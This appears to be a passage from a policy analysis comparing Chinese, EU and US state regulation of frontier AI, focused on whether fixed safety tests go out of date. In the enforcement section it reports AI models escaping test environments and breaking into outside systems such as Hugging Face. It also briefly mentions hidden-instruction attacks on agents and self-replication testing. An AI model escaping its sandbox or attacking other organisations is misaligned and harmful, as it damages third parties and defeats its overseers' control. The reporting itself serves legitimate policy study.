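Chinese developers' record on frontier risks since February 2024 offers mixed evidence on whether a prescriptive rule makes companies stop at the legal minimum. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed voluntary commitments to assess models before release and keep testing them, with red-teaming and alignment checks. An updated version in July 2025 added the misuse of AI in high-risk fields, and its signatories included five companies that had not signed the first.

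The most detailed work came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit that also helped draft the 2024 document. In July 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework covering cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits on dangerous abilities. For biology, it recommends two published benchmarks, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had passed most of the company's quick biology tests, so a regulator who wrote WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench into law might soon have to replace them.

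DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive hacking but has not published the results, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests were any good or whether DeepSeek changed anything because of them. A signed voluntary pledge gives outsiders even weaker evidence about a company's safety practices.

None of this shows that the content tests held back work on other risks. Companies might neglect frontier risks because they are racing each other, because they have less computing power and think their models are not dangerous yet, or because nobody requires the work. To test whether the standard is responsible, a researcher could compare what safety teams did before and after it appeared. A researcher could also compare companies that serve the public with laboratories that do not, since Geopolitechs says that research use was exempt from the ban on unfiled models.

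The best evidence for diversion comes from police inspections of AI models and services that had already filed or registered, which the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau organised during 2026. *Generative AI Safety Needs Us All to Protect It* (National Business Daily, 2026) reports the bureau's finding that most operators were still putting their protective resources into reducing wrong outputs. They lacked verifiable controls over what happened to the models' output, how data moved and who used the data.

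The bureau also reminded companies that filing is a condition of entering the market and does not prove that a service is safe. It told firms that offer the public a service built on someone else's filed model to complete their own registration and safety assessment rather than rely on that filing. It said companies most commonly pretend to comply by buying security equipment and leaving it unused, or by announcing rules and not following them.

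Critics of prescriptive rules would predict this result, and the account comes from a government with no wish to embarrass its own system. Companies put their resources into the areas with numerical tests. But the bureau did not blame the standard, and the published account gives no count of companies and no comparison with the years before the tests. Chinese companies also have strong reasons to watch what their chatbots say about politics, regardless of any technical standard. The unused equipment and unenforced rules look more like box-ticking than like the result of an outdated test. The 2025 standard makes box-ticking fairly easy because the assessor checks many of its duties by reading files. For backdoors, the assessor looks for a technical plan and records of checks, and doesn't have to search the model itself.

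The translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, say it is unclear how far the stricter parts of the standard can be enforced, given the fierce competition and the speed at which Chinese companies release new models.

### New standards for agents

An AI agent can do harm without producing forbidden content, for example by deleting a customer's files, paying the wrong person or following instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. The 2025 standard defines a generative AI service as one that provides text, images, audio, video or other content, and its 90% test applies to that content. Even a perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how a model will act when it has a password and access to a bank account.

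Chinese officials have begun to fill this gap. In July 2026 the standards authorities approved work on a mandatory national standard for the security of agents that serve the public. Yi (2026), in *World's First Mandatory National Standard on Agent Security Formally Approved*, explains that they did so because the danger has spread from a system's output to its actions, including leaking information, exceeding its permissions, misusing tools and drifting from the user's intention. The drafters, led by China Mobile and two government-linked bodies, are supposed to turn broad prohibitions into requirements that laboratories can test. Unlike the standard for chatbots, this one would be binding in its own right.

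The agent standard may take a while. The chatbot standard took about 18 months to go from its May 2024 draft to taking effect. At that pace, the agent standard would not apply until January 2028, even if a draft had been ready on the day of approval. In the meantime, developers can follow less formal texts, such as a guide to AI assistants from the state news site Xinhuanet and its partners, which grades security on five levels and covers memory, tool use and cooperation between agents. Cao and Xiang (2026), in *Guide to Security Grading for Assistant Agents Released*, contrast it with earlier industry standards that mostly covered model output. Xinhuanet was promoting its own guide, but the comparison fits the 2025 standard well enough. Science and Technology Daily's *Agents Get a Self-Regulation Pact for Secure Interconnection* (2026) reports a voluntary pledge on agents by 20 organisations,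 including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba.

A new national plan calls for better assessment and filing of agents, on-device models and services that imitate human company, according to Legal Daily's *Allocating Cybersecurity Duties Sensibly in the Use of Agents* (2026). CAC has already started on some of these types. The 133 services that completed filing in September and October 2026 included three that run on phones and one that offers humanlike interaction.

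The tests for ordinary models may change next. In July 2026 a research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies to build a new safety benchmark, because it thought current frameworks could not meet complex safety needs. The centre had helped to draft the 2025 standard. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that the benchmark will use automated stress tests and jailbreak attempts, with human oversight. That would improve on a company's own list of questions. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the existing standard. If the risks themselves are also the same, Chinese developers will have a better way to find forbidden content but still no required test of whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon.

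## The EU AI Act: a number in the law and methods left to codes and standards

China's standard sets pass marks for what a chatbot may write. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also contains a well-known number, but it only determines which models face the strictest duties. The Act leaves the methods for meeting those duties to other documents, which different bodies write and can revise at different speeds.

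| Part of the Act | Style of rule | Who supplies the detail | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | Numerical trigger | The legislature | The European Commission, the EU's executive |
| Duty to evaluate the most capable models and reduce their risks | Principles-based | A voluntary Code of Practice | Drafters convened by the Commission's AI Office |
| Risk plans and reports under the Code | Management-based | Each developer | Each developer |
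| Duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | Principles-based | European standards bodies | The standards bodies |
| The point at which duties begin | Legal definition | The legislature | Only the legislature |

### What the number measures

The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as amended to 27 July 2026, puts a general-purpose model in the "systemic risk" class if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP). A common approximation for language models is:

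training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold.

The developer of a model above the Act's threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size (WilmerHale, *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its test results and reach in the EU market. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

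The Act uses training compute as a proxy for a model's ability, which nobody can test before the model exists. Recital 111, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes the number as an "initial threshold" that the Commission is expected to adjust and supplement with benchmarks of what models can do.

### How the number loses accuracy

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, matching a 10^25 FLOP model from August 2024 would take about 9 × 10^23 FLOP by December 2026, an eleventh as much. The paper's range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, so the compute needed could be anywhere from about a fiftieth to a quarter of the original.

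Developers can also stay below the compute threshold through distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a large one. The Commission's guidelines partly prevent this. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a developer who distils a model has to count the original's compute when determining whether the result is a general-purpose model. This is easy if the developer trained both models, but a company that has quietly copied a rival's model through its public interface may not know how much compute the original used and has little reason to find out.

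The count also stops at deployment, so it leaves out the computation a model uses to work through a question. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that performed better the longer it worked on a problem. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding, although it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in a California bill from that year.

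More and more models exceed the Act's compute threshold. Only a few did when negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, but the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 by June 2025. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance firm, still gave the count as "30+" in May 2026, which is probably too low. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. It also forecasts that a threshold set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

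The Commission can change the number by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. The Act obliges it to amend the threshold "when necessary", and the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the number as under review. But 10^25 was still in the consolidated text of July 2026, two years after the Act came into force. A quick amendment procedure doesn't help much if the Commission can't decide what the new threshold should be.

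Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall depends on its aim. It should fall if the aim is to catch every model above a fixed level of danger, because efficiency gains let developers reach that level with less compute. But cheaper hardware also pushes ordinary models over the threshold, so it should rise if the aim is to catch only frontier models. The Act lists both trends as reasons for an update without giving either priority.

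The outdated threshold has probably done only modest harm so far. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the most powerful new models are likely to exceed any threshold lawmakers set today, so the leading developers remain covered. They worry more that it will divert a regulator with few experts to models that no longer matter. The threshold does not block better safety methods, since it doesn't prescribe any. It could give false assurance about a small but dangerous model, unless the Commission notices and designates it.

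### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base regulation on the company rather than the model, for example by covering any developer that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research or computing. They argue that compute will become harder to define as well as less informative. For example, regulators would have to decide whether to count the computation wasted when a training run fails and restarts, or the computation a model used to discover a better design for its successor. Under Recital 111, the computation used to generate synthetic training data counts, which settles one such question, but developers will keep creating new ones.

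A company trigger would also cover dangers not tied to any one model, such as an employee who sabotages safety systems or leaks a secret training method. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the covered companies should have to do, so their proposal is compatible with strict or light rules.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that developers can calculate compute before training starts. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the Act's recitals rely on this, since companies have to plan and reserve computing capacity and so should know when a model will meet the test. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that outsiders can check the figure. They recommend using it only as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, and think it a poor basis for choosing safeguards.

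This is a good reply to anyone who would rather wait for test results, but a weaker one to Ball and Ramakrishnan, because a company also knows its annual budget in advance. A spending trigger can miss a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply. The two triggers miss different cases, so a law could use both, as some American states have done.

### What "state of the art" requires

*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". "Standardised" and "state of the art" conflict because a protocol usually becomes standard after many people have used it, and in this field researchers may have something better by then.

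The Code of Practice favours the newer method. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and the Commission published the Code in July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories to that chapter promise "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations". The chapter's glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". The chapter lists question sets, red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people with a task only as examples. It also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Unlike the Chinese standard, it sets no quota of questions and no pass mark.

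The Code's numbers are mostly deadlines for the developer:

- Send the AI Office a new or updated safety framework within five business days of confirming it.
- Assess the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if there is reason to think it inadequate.
- Update the safety report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.
- Report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model within five days, and a death within ten.

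This is close to what Schuett and colleagues recommended, with specific rules on reporting and loose ones on testing. The Code also suggests that developers run lighter tests at set points during a model's life, such as when the computation available at the time of use increases. These tests make up for some of what the 10^25 threshold leaves out.

The Act sets no review date for the Code. *Article 56* requires the AI Office to encourage its revision "as appropriate", in particular as standards emerge. If the Office is busy or a revision is unpopular, the text could stay the same for years. That would matter less than it did with the NRC's cooling calculation, because a duty to use the latest methods becomes more demanding as methods improve, even if nobody amends it.

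Developers who prefer another approach have two options. A company that follows neither the Code nor an official standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", a clause that The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.56* traces to Article 53. A recital in the Code also recognises developers who achieve "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" by more efficient means, and suggests that others consider adopting those means. These clauses give developers more room than the one in China's 2024 document, but they are untested, and the Commission has not yet shown how much proof it will require.

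It is also unclear how far one developer's invention obliges others to match it. If automated red-teaming like Anthropic's is now the forefront, a rival that relies on human testers may no longer be keeping its own promise, even if Anthropic never shares the system. The developer judges this first. The AI Office can then question that judgment, demand documents or test the model itself, with advice from a panel of independent scientists. A company that disagrees with a decision can go to the EU's courts. The AI Office could come to prefer one test, as the FDA settled on two trials, and developers would soon learn to run that test.

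For now, the Code's limited legal force makes such lock-in less likely. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, confirms that following a code does not create the presumption of conformity that comes with following an official standard. It also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal legal act.

This flexibility leaves a regulator little fixed text to enforce. Stelling and colleagues scored developers' frameworks, and the median score was 18%. None reached 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. Many developers promised only that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause. The AI Office can ask for better frameworks, but if it accepts ones like these, the duty to be at the forefront will have little effect.

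### The standards that did not arrive

The Act's rules for high-risk uses cover AI in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing, and in products such as medical devices. The rules set broad duties. For example, a system that screens job applicants must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. An employer or software company would still want to know what level is appropriate, which applicants it is measured on, and who measures it.

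In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to answer such questions by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The duties for most of these uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, so companies faced legal requirements with no official explanation of how to meet them. The Act let the Commission write substitute specifications, but those were also late, and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were not in place on time.

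The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed a postponement in November 2025. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

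The harm here came from missing detail rather than outdated detail. Job applicants will wait 16 months longer for protection, and companies that prepared early did so partly by guesswork. If the legislature had written the technical methods into the Act, the duties could have started on time, though with methods from 2023 or earlier. Methods that old might have been acceptable for measuring a hiring tool's error rate, but they would not have been acceptable for testing a frontier model.

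Late standards can also be out of date when they arrive. Under the earlier model of rulemaking delays, a method that committees chose in May 2023 would have a 53% chance of still being the best in July 2026 if methods last five years on average, and a 4% chance if they last one. The committees can update their drafts, but that takes more time. Once a standard is official, the presumption of conformity may lock in its method.

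A transitional rule may cause lock-in sooner. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change. If the company significantly redesigns the system, all of those duties apply. A company with a better way to reduce bias might therefore leave an old system unchanged, much as American power companies kept old coal plants running.

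The amendment does show that the EU can revise its AI law fairly quickly, in about eight months from proposal to publication. Uuk makes a similar point in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* about the original negotiations, when legislators added a set of rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation and helped shape the Act. Rewriting a bill is easier than amending a law already in force, so the 2026 amendment is better evidence. But its most important change was a delay, which is easier to agree on than a new technical requirement.

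The amendment banned AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, including general image tools whose makers lack adequate safeguards. The recitals list possible safeguards, such as filters and refusal training, but the test is whether the safeguards match the state of the art and demonstrably work. The amendment also replaced a planned compulsory template for monitoring high-risk systems after sale with a voluntary one.

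### The first enforcement cases

Duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. A hard case had already arisen in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude had attacked three outside organisations during testing. In September, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google reported that a Gemini model had got into three companies' systems.

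The AI Office has asked developers of the most advanced models for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor use. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the Office found them insufficient. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

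It is unclear whether the Act applies to the two companies' incidents. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exclusion covers the incidents because they happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

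The Commission has some support for a wider reading. According to OpenAI's report, a research model that the company used only internally played the broadest role in the Hugging Face attack, and *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that such models may fall under the Act. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) notes that an exception for purely internal use does not extend to systemic-risk models. This supports the wider reading only if the company has already built the model into a system that it uses or sells. The research exclusion also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The agents did reach the real world, but nobody planned that, and the drafters had planned trials in mind.

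The same uncertainty affects incident reports. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about it. If a regulator hears of escapes only when the law requires a report or a company volunteers one, it will struggle to judge whether anyone's methods are state of the art.

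The least adaptable part of the Act is therefore its definition of when the duties begin. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) observes that the Act treats AI as a product. A household appliance rarely hurts anyone before it leaves the factory, but an AI model can break into another company's systems during testing. The Commission can amend the compute threshold, and the AI Office can have the Code rewritten, but neither can extend the law to models that it excludes. Legislators did not change the exclusion in the July amendment, which they adopted before OpenAI's disclosure. Unless they revisit it, the courts will decide how broadly it applies, but only if the Commission brings a case and a company appeals.

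## American frontier AI laws: from SB 1047 to published safety frameworks

The EU's law sets broad duties and leaves the methods to a code. In August 2024, California's legislature passed a similar bill, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047). Opponents warned that it would lock in immature safety methods, and the governor vetoed it a month later. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that let developers write their own safety rules.

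### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. It required developers, before training such a model, to protect it against theft, make sure they could shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe a testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown clearly enough for an outsider to check whether staff had followed it.

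SB 1047 would have required developers to assess, before releasing a model, whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. They would have had to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

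Most of SB 1047's requirements were management-based, and the bill also imposed a broad duty of reasonable care. It named no benchmark, training technique or passing score. Its prescriptive parts were the shutdown capability, the repeatable test records, the reporting deadline, and the identity checks it required cloud providers to run on customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model. Only the shutdown capability was a safeguard on the model itself, and better research is unlikely to make it obsolete.

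State guidance was a more likely source of lock-in. Developers would have had to "consider" guidance from standards bodies and a state agency, and auditors would have had to follow that agency's regulations, so any test named in the guidance or regulations could have become the default.

### "Locking the industry in"

The version of SB 1047 before the legislature in July 2024 gave the state more power, including a new Frontier Model Division to define standards. Anthropic (2024) set out its objections in a letter of 23 July and offered to support the bill if legislators made a long list of changes. It accepted that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks and that each should have a safety plan. But it argued that best practices were still a matter of original research, so state agencies could easily be wrong about what worked. As evidence, it cited its own policy,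 which its leaders had spent months drafting. Staff still found many ambiguities in it the first time they applied it to a product.

The letter's warning about "locking the industry in" to poor practices appears in its list of minor changes. It concerned the requirement for precise, repeatable testing procedures, which Anthropic wanted legislators to relax. This requirement is a weak example of the danger, because a developer that has to write down its tests can still change them for the next model, and outsiders who can repeat a test are more likely to find its faults.

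Anthropic proposed that companies should have to publish a safety plan, but that the state should not dictate its contents. Before a disaster, the state could act only if a company had no plan, failed to carry out its plan or lied about it, or if a catastrophe was imminent. After a disaster, a company would share liability if its plan fell short of best practice in a way that contributed to the harm.

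Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. A developer worth $30 billion loses no more from a $300 billion catastrophe than from a $30 billion one, so it has too little reason to prevent the larger one. Courts would also judge the quality of the developer's safety plan only after people had died.

Legislators took some of the advice. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, they dropped the Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury, and they replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version it had suggested. Anthropic now thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain. OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, according to Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door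 Open*, while Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, supported it.

In its August letter, Anthropic also made two points that weaken the general case against prescriptive rules. It expected such rules to make more sense once best practices had settled, perhaps in as little as two to three years, between August 2026 and August 2027. It also thought companies should be made to invest in safety science because the field was immature, and that the bill would do this by linking their liability to the quality of their plans. If that is right, a law can increase spending on safety research, which opponents expect it to reduce.

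### The veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom wrote that solutions to catastrophic risk were "rapidly evolving" and that regulation had to keep pace with the technology. His main objection, though, was that the bill regulated only the largest models, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company used its system in a high-risk setting. Neither objection was that the bill would lock in a particular safety method. Orrick's *California Gov. Newsom Vetoes Controversial Frontier AI Bill* (2024) reports that state senator Scott Wiener, who co-authored the bill, replied that the veto left the industry to police itself.

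The bill's $100 million cost threshold would have become outdated. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 note in the Washington University Law Review, points out that the state agency could update the compute threshold but could not lower the dollar figure. The note cites a projection that the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. At a steady rate of decline, such a run would cost less than $100 million within about a year and a half. The bill would also have raised the dollar threshold every year with inflation. It would still have covered the most expensive models, but it would soon have stopped covering new models as large as those of 2024.

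### What the California experts concluded

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a group whose three leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. Li had opposed SB 1047 and ran an AI startup (Fortune, 2024). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any particular bill and drew mostly on the history of other technologies.

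In their account of the internet, an insecure design became locked in without any law requiring it. Engineers designed the early network for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a student's program spread to between 5% and 10% of all connected machines within a day, but policymakers kept responding to incidents one at a time. The insecure design survived as the network became commercial, and people built on it until changing it was too expensive. The same could happen with AI agents if policymakers wait for the science to settle.

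The report also defends some prescriptive rules. California's building code limits each step of a household stair to a height of 7.5 inches, and builders still put up homes every day. The code keeps changing as engineers learn more about earthquakes and fire. This example works better as evidence that detailed rules don't always stifle an industry than as a model for frontier AI, because the right stair height depends on human legs, which don't change from year to year as AI systems do.

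For AI, Bommasani and colleagues recommend "trust but verify", in which developers disclose what they know about their models and outsiders check it. They warn that disclosure is often insufficient by itself. From 1966, American tobacco companies had to print a one-line health warning on cigarette packs, but they kept much stronger evidence to themselves. Bommasani and colleagues also want governments to be able to change both the measure that decides which companies a law covers and the threshold set on it.

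### The dispute over New York's bill

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act the same month. That version required a yearly audit and a written safety protocol with "reasonable" protections, and it banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Frazier (2025), who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, argued in *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act* that such vague words could entrench bad methods too. State judges seldom have much training in AI, he pointed out, so the first few to rule might misunderstand what counts as a reasonable safeguard, and later courts might feel bound to follow them. He expected developers to protect themselves with ever-longer test reports, which he called "accountability theatre", and doubted that there were enough qualified auditors. He also thought an understaffed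 attorney general might pursue the smallest developers because they would be the easiest to beat.

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, replied two weeks later in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025). He accepted many of these criticisms but thought they would apply to almost any law, since every statute has vague terms and every regulator has a limited budget. Neither SB 1047 nor the RAISE Act imposed a particular safety measure. Salib argued that anyone who rejected these bills should be able to describe a better law and explain why Congress was likely to pass it. He saw no sign of such a law, so he thought defeating the bill would probably leave no law at all. If states later passed conflicting or badly written laws, Congress could still override them.

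Frazier's point about precedent adds to the ossification argument because it applies to the flexible rules that opponents of prescriptive rules usually prefer. But the danger is smaller than with a test named in a statute, because a court applying a "reasonable" standard can consider a new method in the next case. Salib's advice to act looks better with hindsight. He guessed that other states would copy a workable law instead of writing incompatible ones, and so far they have.

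### Three laws on published frameworks

Newsom signed SB 53, California's second attempt, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies most of its duties to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including how it sets danger thresholds, uses outside assessors, secures model weights and manages risks from models it uses only internally. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which analysed a July 2025 version, observed that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these plans. The bill also did not require a shutdown capability.

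New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Anthropic had criticised a similar bill for being too prescriptive. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments brought the act close to California's law and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeats. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also requires a yearly independent audit.

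| Law | What it requires | Who writes the safety content | How it is updated | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, reasonable care, incident reports within 72 hours | The developer, after considering official guidance | The developer reviews its protocol yearly; a state agency updates the compute threshold yearly | Independent auditors and the Attorney General |
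| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Published framework, report with each new model, incident reports within 15 days | The developer | The developer reviews its framework yearly; only the legislature can change who is covered | The Attorney General; no required audit |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Published safety protocols, incident reports within 72 hours | The developer | The developer revises its protocols; a new state office can write rules | The new office and the Attorney General; no required audit |
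| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028) | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | The developer | The developer revises its framework | Independent auditors, every year |

None of the three laws in force or about to take effect specifies a safety test, so none directly locks one in. New York's leaves the most room to lock one in later, because its new office in the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules. California and New York let officials accept a federal rule in place of the state's own, but only for incident reporting.

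SB 53 is less adaptable about who must comply. The July draft let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation. Under the final text, the Department of Technology can only send the legislature annual recommendations. The compute threshold is therefore fairly hard to change, although the law's safety content is very easy to change. The European Commission can amend the EU's equivalent threshold itself.

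The Assembly committee had also wanted yearly audits of developers, starting in 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow, but the final law doesn't require any. Illinois will require them from 2028. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the auditors must be independent and suitably experienced and must get access to all the material they need. According to Particle News, they will check whether developers meet their own safety commitments, so a company with weak commitments could still pass. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, since developers operate in all three states.

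### When developers write their own rules

A developer that writes its own framework can replace an outdated test as soon as it finds a better one, but it can lower its standards just as quickly. Under SB 53, a company that makes a "material modification" must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission. The law sets no minimum level of safety, and its list of definitions does not cover "material modification". Zhu found that developers did not disclose 64% of material changes in their own accounts, which suggests that one general justification could leave out a great deal.

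xAI's unexplained removal of its numerical limit on dishonesty is an early test. If SB 53 was in force at the time and applied to the change, xAI owed the public a justification. A duty to explain changes will not do much unless the state enforces it.

Under SB 53, a developer can also keep its ambitious commitments in one document and give the state a more modest one. In a statement on how it complies with the law, Anthropic praised it for ensuring that companies cannot quietly abandon their commitments. But Anthropic complies through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and still treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The promise to pause that it removed in February 2026 was in the voluntary policy. Unless the compliance document contained the same promise, Anthropic could drop it without having to justify the change to California.

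The laws still improve on voluntary policies. Large developers must now have a framework, and they break the law if they mislead the public about whether they follow it. These duties will have the most effect at companies that had vague policies or none.

### How Anthropic's position changed

In July 2025, Anthropic warned in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date "within months". It proposed light disclosure rules for the largest developers. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called transparency alone "no longer sufficient". The rapid progress that had been Anthropic's reason for keeping rules light was now also its reason for strengthening them. Anthropic mentioned that one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities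 that year.

Anthropic (2026) gives the details in a framework written mainly for the US federal government.

| Subject | Proposal of July 2025 | Proposal of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | The developer certifies its own compliance | An independent evaluator also publishes its own view of the risk |
| Reports | A document with each new model | Also a report on overall risk at least every six months |
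| Who is covered | Periodic review | A government agency reviews the criteria at least once a year |
| Unsafe models | No power to stop them | Power to block or deter their release |
| Choice of tests and safeguards | Left to the developer | Still left mostly to the developer |

Anthropic's position in the last row stayed consistent. The June framework lists four dangers that developers must test for (biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three) but does not name a test for any of them. It also suggests replacing the compute threshold with one based on capabilities if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

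The company reversed its position on enforcement. In 2024 it had asked California to abolish the proposed regulator and mostly wait for harm before acting. In 2026 it wanted an agency with powers that might include fines, a ban on releasing further models and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. The company could hold both positions without changing its view of the science, because a government can stop a dangerous release without prescribing how to build a safe model, as long as someone can recognise the danger.

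Anthropic would leave that judgment largely to the evaluators. As one safeguard against government overreach, it suggests barring the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. The agency could act only on specific failings, such as a missing report or an unqualified evaluator, or when the developer's or the independent assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic acknowledges that no mature industry of evaluators exists. It also expects developers to look for the most lenient evaluator, and suggests the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Without a measure like this, the power to block a model could depend on an evaluator the developer chose.

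Anthropic has a commercial interest in these laws. The amendments it proposed in 2024 would have reduced its own legal exposure. Its 2026 proposals resemble things it already does, such as publishing regular risk reports, so complying would cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing. Other parts of those proposals would be expensive for Anthropic too, including fines that rise with global revenue and a rule that compliance gives no immunity from lawsuits.

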